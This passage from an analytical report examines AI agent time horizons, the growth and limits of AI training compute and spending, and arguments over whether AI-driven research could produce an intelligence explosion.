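In 2025, Toby Ord used METR's results to give the constant-error model a simple form. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, like radioactive decay. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* explains that the agent's 50% time horizon is then its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks.

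This model makes a prediction that we can test. If h is the half-life, the success rate on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/h). Setting this equal to 0.8 gives

t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32h.

The 80% horizon should therefore always be 32% of the 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's results on its original suite. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figures for o3 and GPT-5, and *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* (The Decoder) gives those for Claude Opus 4.5.

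| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 36% |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 9% |

The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and much too high for Claude Opus 4.5. Between these two models, the 50% horizon grew fivefold while the 80% horizon grew by only seven minutes.

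The 80% horizons are uncertain, though. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A small change in a model's success rate can therefore move its horizon a long way within that range, which contains all four 80% horizons.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the assumption of a constant error rate. An analysis by Gus Hamilton had persuaded him. Hamilton used a more general formula, the Weibull distribution, in which the chance of success is

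exp(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the length of task an agent can handle, and k determines how the risk of failure changes during the task. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model, usually about 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With a k of 0.6, the 80% horizon is 15% of the 50% horizon, and an agent completes 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, rather than the 25% it would complete if the risk were constant.

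OpenAI's figures also suggest that agents do better on long tasks than the constant-error model predicts. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks should complete about 21% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, but they completed 35%. In March the prediction was 5% and the result was 13%. However, employees choose which tasks to give the agents, so the longer tasks may have been easier in other ways.

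Some tasks suit a model and others do not, whatever their length. The easy ones keep the average success rate up on long tasks, and the hard ones keep it down on short tasks. This would explain the averages more simply than agents becoming more reliable as they get further into a task. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if repeated runs were independent, about 60% of sets would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%.

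The constant-error model is therefore a poor guide to very high reliability. Another standard formula fits METR's data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. The main result of the algebra still holds, however. According to Hamilton's analysis, newer models improved mainly through a larger λ, while k barely changed. If k stays the same, doubling λ doubles the feasible length at every success rate.

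### Linear and exponential progress

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score, appears to show slower progress than time horizons do. The index has risen in roughly a straight line, while time horizons have grown exponentially. OpenAI's November report cites Epoch's estimate that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

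Epoch's index and METR's time horizon can describe the same progress. Epoch scores each model's ability while also estimating the difficulty of the tests, much as Elo ratings measure players against one another. METR's formula also contains an ability score, α, but METR converts it into minutes as 2^(α/β). If α rises by the same amount every year, the time horizon is multiplied by the same factor every year. If the horizon doubles every 89 days while Epoch's index gains 14 to 16 points a year, each doubling corresponds to a gain of 3.5 to 4 points.

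Nguyen and Fithian checked this by plotting the models' estimated abilities directly. After they rescaled the scores, the plot was almost identical to METR's logarithmic chart.

The conversion works because the difficulty of METR's tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the time they take people. If difficulty rose in proportion to that time, steady gains in ability would add only a fixed number of minutes to the horizon each year. The relationship is uneven even on the existing tasks. Nguyen and Fithian find that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. They see no reason to assume that the pattern will hold for longer tasks.

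The index may not stay on a straight line either. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent several weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the index Anthropic uses. The estimate included unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump.

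### More compute for each task

Developers can also use more inference compute on each task, most simply by letting the model reason for longer. METR's Megan Kinniment said that giving agents more tokens improved their results only up to a point (Infobae, *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites*, 2025).

Another way is to try the same task repeatedly and keep an attempt that works. Under the constant-error model, the average number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the task. An agent with a half-life of one hour needs an average of two attempts at a one-hour task, 16 at a four-hour task and 256 at an eight-hour task. Doubling the number of attempts adds only one hour to the feasible length, as in step 3 of the hardware argument. *Agent economics* concludes that cheaper computing would barely extend the range of tasks on which agents cost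 less than people, because human costs grow only in proportion to the length of the task.

Real agents' success rates fall more slowly on long tasks than this calculation predicts, but repeated attempts also help less than it predicts when a model keeps failing at the same tasks. If GPT-5 had an independent 50% chance in every attempt at a task near its horizon, six attempts would solve 98% of such tasks. Since it always failed on about a third of them, six attempts solve only about two-thirds. Most of the attempts at unsolved Erdős problems were likewise on problems that the model never solved.

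An agent needs far fewer steps if it checks its work along the way than if it repeats the whole task after a failure. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, with a 1% chance of error at each one. An agent that finds out only at the end whether it has failed needs about 23,000 attempts on average, or 23 million steps. If a reliable test catches each mistake immediately and the agent repeats only that step, it needs about 1,010 steps. The work then grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of exponentially. Programs and formal proofs come close to this because a computer can test many of their parts separately. Mistakes in a research project are much harder to detect halfway through.

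METR has also compared the returns to spending on agents and on people. In a test described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models could each spend up to $10,000 per run trying to speed up the training of a small language model, which volunteers had already improved many times. METR estimated, with great uncertainty, that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Depending on the model, human work became the better buy at budgets from $0 to $3,300. Agents were often cheaper for small improvements, but people got more out of larger budgets.

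### If compute growth slows

Time horizons and compute have both grown exponentially, so slower growth in compute could slow the growth of time horizons. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates by how much. In its model, the time horizon is a power of training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Researchers improve efficiency by running experiments, which also take compute. If compute grows half as fast, efficiency and the time horizon eventually do too, so a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14.

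Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025. To separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because each developer had used much the same methods across its family. On logarithmic scales, the time horizon rose with training compute in roughly a straight line over about four orders of magnitude, levelling off slightly at the top. They do not consider the evidence decisive.

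They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, which imply slower growth in compute from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The delay is longer because more of the progress needed to reach this harder goal would take place after the slowdown.

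The model assumes that compute is the bottleneck for improving algorithms, so it rules out AI systems speeding up research without more hardware. It also starts from steady growth in time horizons, but METR's January figures show faster growth since 2024. *METR time horizons* links the faster pace to reinforcement learning and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of compute. METR's report on Anthropic fits neither account well. It found no sign of a slowdown by October 2026, and METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration.

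## Where the growth in AI compute comes from

The compute used to train leading AI models has grown by a factor of four to five a year, while the number of calculations a dollar of hardware buys has grown by a factor of less than 1.5. Developers made up the difference mainly by spending more, and spending cannot grow several times faster than the economy for long.

### Chips, speed and time

The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. Chips spend part of the time waiting for data, so the actual compute is lower than their top speed implies. Epoch AI measured how each factor has grown since 2018 in the largest training runs.

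| Factor | Growth a year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | about a quarter |
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | about two-fifths |
| Length of the run | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | about a third |
| Total training compute | 4.17 times | 3.74–4.62 | |

The three factors multiply to only about 3.6, because developers disclose different details about different models. Developers may also have learned to keep chips busier. In the 22 models with usable figures, the share of top speed that chips achieved grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year.

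The first row of the table includes gains from lower precision. Halving the number of bits used to store each value roughly doubles a chip's speed, which equals about five months of growth at a fivefold yearly rate.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) looks at the machines instead of the training runs. The performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, which is a factor of 2.5 a year, with equal contributions from more chips and better ones. Their hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year and their power use by a factor of 2.0. Performance per dollar therefore rose by about a third each year, and performance per watt by about a quarter. Systems with more than 10,000 chips were rare in 2019, but by 2024 the company xAI had one with 200,000. Training compute grew faster than the machines' performance, largely because developers also ran the machines for longer.

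### What money contributed

Another way to divide the growth is by what developers paid for. Epoch AI puts the long-run improvement in price-performance at 1.35 times a year. If training compute grows fivefold, the rest of the growth is

5 / 1.35 ≈ 3.7 times a year.

Nearly all of this comes from buying more hardware or running it longer on one model, and both cost money. If runs get 1.4 times longer each year, spending on hardware has to grow about 2.6-fold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) separately estimates that investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade.

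Suppose developers froze their spending and the length of their runs. Training compute would then grow only as fast as price-performance, and a tenfold increase would take

ln(10)/ln(1.35) ≈ 7.7 years,

compared with 1.4 years at fivefold growth. Even at the faster 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for 2023 to 2025, it would take 5.8 years.

### Forecasts that the trend would last, or end

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which made the growth famous, reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. Moore's Law would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. From 1959 to 2012, training compute had doubled about every two years.

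OpenAI attributed the faster growth mainly to researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most large results used one to eight graphics chips, and by 2016 some used 100. OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years, since the hardware for the largest runs cost only millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

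In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated how long spending could keep up with the growth in AI compute. Compute per experiment grew tenfold about every year, while its price fell tenfold only every four to 12 years, so the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Starting from AlphaGo Zero, which cost about $10 million, he estimated that a technology company able to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach its limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government would reach its limit in five to six years if it could spend $200 billion, or 1% of the country's economic output, about the same share as the Manhattan Project took at its peak. Much cheaper specialised hardware might add another three or four years.

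The trend broke much sooner than that. GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute (one is about 10²⁰ operations), compared with 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero in 2017. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* counts less than one doubling from 2018 to 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years, and estimates that GPT-3 cost $5 million to $12 million. Carey was right that the trend would end, and he had called his dates upper bounds, but it ended when the largest runs still cost less than a thousandth of his limit for a company. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was wrong when he told a committee of the US Congress in 2018 that he expected the trend to continue for five more years.

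Part of the apparent break in the trend came from counting the AlphaGo systems, which used most of their compute to generate data by playing games against themselves. Epoch AI found that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards. Without them, growth still slowed once training runs passed about 10²² FLOP, possibly because developers then needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI estimated that compute doubled every six months over the whole deep-learning period, which is fourfold growth a year.

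In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) projected OpenAI's original trend in training compute forward, using the prices Google charged to rent its AI chips. A model on that trend would cost as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026. If a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years, the cost would still pass US GDP by May 2027. They also estimated that by the end of 2025 a single model would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. Even if they had undercounted the chips tenfold, the trend would reach this limit only a year later.

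They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, and that it might already have done so, since GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted. The trend did break. Extrapolated to early 2025, it gave roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, while the largest models had used perhaps 3 × 10²⁶, several hundred times less.

They also expected future progress to depend more on algorithms and less on larger budgets, but this part of the forecast was inaccurate. Training compute grew about fivefold a year from AlexNet in 2012 to those models of early 2025, which was far slower than OpenAI's trend line but much faster than Moore's Law. A shortage of memory bandwidth did not stop this growth, although Asterisk had described a scenario in which it would delay GPT-5 until 2040. OpenAI released a model with that name in 2025, and by then developers had already trained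 models with roughly 15 times the compute of GPT-4.

A median estimate of the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years is about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In his article, Carey expected the trend to reach this figure within 3.5 years, but developers took about twice as long to get within a factor of two of it. Estimates for the brain vary by many orders of magnitude, so the comparison is little help in predicting when AI should match a person.

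Garfinkel pointed out in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that OpenAI's data could equally be a reason to expect less from AI. If the progress since 2012 had required a 300,000-fold increase in compute, each increase had produced less progress than people assumed, and progress would slow once the increases stopped. His argument is still a good reason to ask how long spending can grow.

### Spending in 2026

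Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from the year before, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after the companies' first-quarter results. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), most of it is for AI, but some pays for buildings, power contracts and the upkeep of older systems. The total is more than three times the largest budget Carey imagined for a government experiment, though it pays for a whole industry's data centres. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports $156 billion of such spending in the first quarter and a projection of over $1 trillion for 2027.

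AI developers' own spending has grown faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI cites Brockman's testimony that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025.

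Revenue has so far sustained the expansion. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in one quarter. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, even though the largest developers plan projects that cost far more than their profits.

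The growth in Anthropic's spending almost has to slow before 2030, however profitable AI becomes. In late 2026 the company is spending about $40 billion a year. If that quadrupled every year, it would reach $160 billion in late 2027, $640 billion in late 2028 and $2.6 trillion in late 2029, more than three times what the four giants together planned to spend in 2026.

Demand is not currently limiting growth. Epoch AI's brief cites a rough estimate that the number of tokens the world's AI chips can produce grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in August and September 2026 for safety reasons, so the pauses are not evidence of a shortage of money or chips.

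### Longer runs

Of the sources of growth in AI compute, longer training runs will probably reach their limit first. The length of runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. But besides paying to rent the chips for longer, a developer who starts a long run early has to use the chips and methods available at the start, while a rival who starts later can use better ones.

To see how long a run should last, suppose that a model has to be ready on a fixed date and that training takes T years. Chips improve 1.35 times a year per dollar and algorithms threefold, so together they improve about 4.05 times. Starting T years before the deadline gives the developer T years of computing at an efficiency 4.05^T times lower than at the end. The useful total is proportional to

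T × 4.05^(−T),

which is largest when T = 1/ln(4.05), or about 0.71 years. That is 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate, and its range runs from six to 14 months. At the current pace the largest runs will reach this length around May 2027, though it could be any time between August 2025 and September 2029.

If training runs stop getting longer and nothing replaces that growth, training compute grows about 3.6-fold instead of fivefold. Developers could make up the loss by adding chips faster, but they would run into the other limits sooner.

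### Electricity, chips and memory

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* is the most detailed estimate of the physical limits on AI scaling. It dates from 2024, when training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest training run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as GPT-4.

The power needed grows more slowly than the compute. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips, which needed 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. The run projected for 2030 is 5,000 times larger. But the study expects chips to become four times as efficient and 8-bit numbers to double that efficiency, and runs lasting three times as long would spread the energy over more days. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times the power of Llama 3.1, or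 roughly six gigawatts. That is more than any aluminium smelter uses, but about half a percent of the generating capacity of the United States.

The table shows the largest run that each limit would allow in 2030, with the study's range of uncertainty.

| Limit | Largest run (FLOP) | Compared with 2 × 10²⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 0.05 to 1.5 times |
| Power at several sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 0.1 to 10 times |
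| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 0.5 to 25 times |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 0.3 to 1,000 times |
| Communication delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 15 to 500 times |

Epoch AI concludes that 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is probably feasible and that power will be the first limit, followed by chips. The low ends of the study's first four ranges fall short of the trend, so an earlier slowdown is still possible.

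Time limits the supply of electricity more than money does. Paying for new gas plants to power H100s would have added only about 20% to the cost of the chips, and by the study's estimate, power will cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. Companies can build a gas or solar plant in under two years. But a new transmission line takes about ten years in the United States, a connection to the grid recently took five years on average, and a large transformer can take two. A developer who needs several gigawatts in 2030 therefore has to arrange much of the supply years ahead.

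So far the largest developers have planned for more power than Epoch AI expected. Epoch AI's study assumed that US data centres would have about 30 gigawatts for AI by 2030 and that the best-supplied company might control a third of it. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number in 2027, according to Epoch AI. It may miss that forecast, and its sites may be spread over several countries. If it meets the forecast and can devote about half of its capacity to one model, it will have enough power in 2027 for a training run of the size expected in 2030 on the current trend.

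Chip production has been limited by the supply of high-bandwidth memory and by advanced packaging, the process that joins stacks of this memory to each processor. The processors themselves were less scarce. The two million H100s expected for 2024 would have used only about 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of processors. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that packaging and memory still limited the output of AI chips in 2025. TSMC planned to increase its packaging capacity by 60% a year through 2026, and forecasts for the growth of high-bandwidth memory ranged from about 45% to 60%.

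If the number of chips grows by 60% a year and each new chip is 1.6 times as fast, output grows about 2.5 times a year. This helps explain Epoch AI's finding that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023.

Leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total only if they take a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined compute grows fourfold a year and the total grows 2.5-fold, their share grows 1.6-fold a year and reaches 100% in about three years. They will not get all of it, because Google, Meta and Chinese companies want chips too. Unless manufacturers speed up, the developers' growth should therefore fall towards 2.5-fold a year by about 2028.

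Communication delays become a constraint later. Training adjusts the weights in a series of updates. Each update has to pass through every layer of the network and finish before the next can start. Using more examples in each update lets more chips work at once, but beyond a certain number, the model learns little from the extra examples. This limits how much useful training any design can get in a given number of months. If compute kept growing fourfold a year after 2030, runs would reach the study's range for this limit between 2032 and 2034. In 2022, when one copy of the largest models already filled 280 chips, Lohn and Musser thought that coordinating so many was arguably the main obstacle. Engineers have since managed clusters of more than 100,000.

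### Compute outside the largest run

Epoch AI assumed in its study that a company could put about 80% of its AI capacity into one training run. In practice, developers use a much smaller share. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and evidence from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai also suggests that final training runs take a minority of research compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, probably including its experiments, and about $2.7 billion on running its models for customers.

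A company's largest training run can shrink while its total compute grows. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. GPT-4.5 was a very large model trained mainly on text. For GPT-5, OpenAI appears to have used a smaller model and put more effort into reinforcement learning, because this approach brought larger gains for the money at the time. GPT-5 also generates long chains of reasoning before answering hard questions, which shifts some of the compute from training to use.

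This makes training compute a weaker measure of progress. A developer who uses ten times as much compute for reasoning may get a better answer without a larger training run, and most published trends would not show the improvement. It also affects the forecasts, since companies that are short of chips have to choose between training a larger model and serving more customers. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and inference. If inference took half instead, and the shares for training and experiments shrank equally, training would have a quarter less compute.

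### Better algorithms

Developers also get more out of the same hardware by improving their algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a method needs to reach a given result, so if efficiency triples in a year, a developer can match last year's model with a third of the compute. Multiplying hardware growth by algorithmic growth gives the growth in what researchers call effective compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold a year.

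The last factor, growth in algorithmic efficiency, is the least certain. Epoch AI uses an estimate of threefold a year, with a range of twofold to sixfold. Genewein and colleagues cite threefold for image recognition and a newer estimate of about sixfold for recent models. OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 25-fold from 2012 to 2018, an efficiency gain of only 1.7-fold a year. Over a decade, twofold annual growth multiplies efficiency by about 1,000, and sixfold growth multiplies it by about 60 million.

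Some of the disagreement arises because the saving depends on the size of the model. Suppose that an old method's reducible loss falls as A/C^a and a new method's as B/C^b, where C is training compute and b is larger than a. To match the new method at a given C, the old one needs (A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a) of compute. The new method therefore saves a factor of

(A/B)^(1/a) × C^(b/a − 1),

which keeps growing as C grows. If b is 1.2 times a, a developer who trains with a thousand times the compute gets a saving four times as large from the same invention.

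An earlier estimate put the gain in language models' algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues used small experiments and a survey of other work, and could account for less than a hundredfold gain, or about 1.5 times a year, no faster than hardware improved. Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with model size, from modest in small models to enormous in the largest.

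If they are right, some of the progress that researchers have credited to better algorithms came from higher spending, because the transformer produced such large gains only after developers built large models. The three factors in effective compute are then not independent, and slower spending would also reduce the gains from algorithms. Their largest figures are extrapolations, though, since nobody has trained an LSTM with as much compute as a leading transformer.

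### Cheaper old abilities, dearer new ones

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen faster than progress in either hardware or algorithms alone would suggest. Genewein and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the price of reaching a given test score fell five- to tenfold a year, and a later estimate of 13-fold. Part of this drop comes from competition and more efficient ways of serving customers. For the compute itself, Genewein and colleagues assume a fourfold fall each year, which would reduce the cost of a $1 billion job to about $250,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. According to Epoch AI, the best freely available models that fit on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the leading models.

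Meanwhile, new abilities have become more expensive to develop. Each new generation needs a larger research budget, and users often pay for longer reasoning to get the best answer. A developer's total spending can therefore rise even as every existing service gets cheaper. Axios calls this a case of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to consume more of it in total.

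The two trends fit what Koch and colleagues found for mathematical solvers, where new methods made problems solvable and cheaper computing then made solving them routine. The trend in the price of a fixed ability is relevant to how quickly today's AI will spread. The argument about exponentially hard problems concerns the other trend, since a harder problem is one that last year's model could not solve at any ordinary price.

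### After 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that exponential growth in training compute, investment, hardware and energy will probably continue until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation, and shortages of chips or power as the most likely causes of a slowdown. In 2024, the think tank CNAS projected AI compute into the early 2040s, allowing for limits on cost and hardware, and did not think growth required a breakthrough in chip design.

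*Slowdown After 2028* argues instead that growth in AI compute will slow when companies can no longer increase their budgets, which it expects between 2027 and 2029. It compares the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with a site in Abilene, Texas, planned to hold 400,000 to 500,000 newer ones in 2026. Raw computing power rises about 160-fold over those four years, or by a factor of 3.55 a year, but computing power per dollar improves by a factor of only 1.39 a year. Once budgets stop growing, a given increase in compute will therefore take almost four times as long.

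The table compares the effects of different growth rates. For a problem that takes 2ⁿ operations, the last column gives the yearly increase in the largest n a computer could handle.

| What continues | Growth a year | Time for a tenfold increase | Added to n each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, as since 2020 | 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.3 |
| Everything except longer runs | 3.6 times | 1.8 years | 1.8 |
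| The industry's growth in new capacity | 2.5 times | 2.5 years | 1.3 |
| Price-performance only | 1.35 times | 7.7 years | 0.4 |

The case for growth up to 2030 is fairly strong, because companies have already ordered much of the hardware and power for the next few years. But the growth rate in the first row is unlikely to last that long. Training runs should stop getting longer around 2027, and the leading developers cannot keep taking a larger share of the world's chips much beyond 2028. Growth of two to three times a year for the largest runs seems more plausible by the end of the decade.

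In the 2030s, spending will probably have to grow more in line with revenue, and eventually with the economy. If spending grew 10% a year and price-performance grew 1.35 times a year, compute would grow about 1.5 times a year, slightly faster than Moore's Law, and a tenfold increase would take almost six years. However, the people who predicted in 2018 and 2022 that the boom would end underestimated how much companies would pay, and the same could happen again if AI earned enough. *AI in 2030* also says that growth could exceed the trend if AI systems do a substantial part of the research themselves.

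## Whether AI research gets harder faster than AI improves it

If AI systems did the research themselves, algorithms might improve fast enough to make up for slower growth in spending. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good made a much stronger claim, that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. But the hardware argument may also apply to designing minds. If each improvement takes much more work than the last, progress could slow down even with a much better designer.

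### Naam's 70%

Ramez Naam argued that AI research gets harder faster than AI improves it in two guest posts in early 2014, which Gwern Branwen quotes in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Naam started from chemistry, where modelling molecules is still hard even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, because even the fastest and crudest methods take work that grows as N². If designing a mind of intelligence N also takes N² effort, Naam wrote, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself.

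To get this figure, count the team's effort as 1 and the AI's as 2. The AI can design a mind for which N² = 2, so N = √2, or about 1.41. Dividing by the AI's own intelligence gives

√2 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.71.

The calculation contradicts its own starting point. Under its formula, a team with an effort of 1 can build only a mind of intelligence 1, but the calculation assumes that the team has built one of intelligence 2. To fit that assumption, the effort needed to build a mind of intelligence N must be N²/4. The AI's effort of 2 is then enough to build a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.83, which is 41% more intelligent than the AI instead of 29% less.

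The gains still shrink, which was Naam's larger point. One of his readers, Paul Baumbart, plotted the results for several levels of difficulty, assuming that an entity of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. The table shows a simple version of such a model, with the same time and hardware for every generation.

| Effort grows as | Start | 1st AI | 2nd AI | 3rd AI | 4th AI | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
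| N | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
| N² | 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 3.36 | 3.67 | 4 |
| N³ | 1 | 2 | 2.52 | 2.72 | 2.79 | 2.83 |

Naam reported a similar pattern in Baumbart's graph. The curve leveled off for almost any difficulty that grew faster than intelligence, and it was lowest when difficulty grew exponentially. The graph left out general hardware progress but included any hardware improvements that the AI itself brought about. Hertling (2014), in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears*, praised both posts but thought the question depended on a series of probabilities that nobody knew precisely.

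### Testing Branwen's replies

Branwen could not work out what model Naam had in mind, since an AI can easily copy itself to produce a successor 100% as intelligent. This also reveals a problem with the table, in which every generation starts from nothing. Real developers start from their last system and only have to do the additional work.

If each generation builds on the last, going from intelligence N to N + 1 under the square law takes about 2N units of work. A designer of intelligence N who does N units a year needs about two years for each step, however high N is, so intelligence grows steadily without leveling off. Under a cube law, each step takes about 3N years, so progress keeps slowing but has no ceiling. If the work doubles with each step, the time for a step also nearly doubles once N is large. Naam was therefore right that these difficulties prevent an explosion, but the ceiling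 came from making each generation start again.

Branwen's main objection is that Naam holds computing power fixed, when an AI could get more of it. With R times as much hardware, the limits in the table rise to 4R under the square law and √(8R) under the cube law, so ten times the hardware would raise them from 4 to 40 and from 2.83 to about 8.9. The objection is sound, but it makes progress depend on the supply of chips, so it does not show that an AI could achieve runaway progress by improving itself.

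Branwen also argues that complexity theory ignores constant factors, such as how fast a designer works. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, since it would work ten times as fast and never stop. If the work required grows with the square of N, doing 50 times as much raises the reachable N about sevenfold. If the work required doubles with each unit of N, the reachable N rises by fewer than six units. In both cases, a fixed gain in speed shortens every step by the same factor, so later steps still take longer than earlier ones.

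Copying AIs could provide a larger factor. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought says in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations may be only in "double digits", while a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an AI. A million copies would be 20,000 times as many as 50 researchers. But researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's efforts, and some ideas have to wait for earlier results. If output grew only as the square root of the number of researchers, 20,000 times as many would produce about 140 times as much. The economist Phil Trammell warns in the title of a report, cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), that such limits "could delay a technological singularity" even after AI takes over research.

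Finally, Branwen argues that a small advantage can have large effects. In 2016, the chess program Komodo's rating gave it an expected score of 94% in a single game against Magnus Carlsen. Branwen calculates that its chance of winning a five-game match would be about 99.8%. But winning at chess only requires being better than the opponent, and a research problem doesn't get easier because a rival is worse at it. This reply is therefore stronger as an argument about AI's effects on the world than about how fast AI can improve itself.

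It still weakens Naam's conclusion. A human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. Branwen thinks each additional neuron probably brought less benefit than the one before, yet people have remade the planet. He adds that an intelligence explosion can matter without continuing forever. Even the limit of 4 in the table would mean an AI four times as capable as the team that started the process.

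### The threshold

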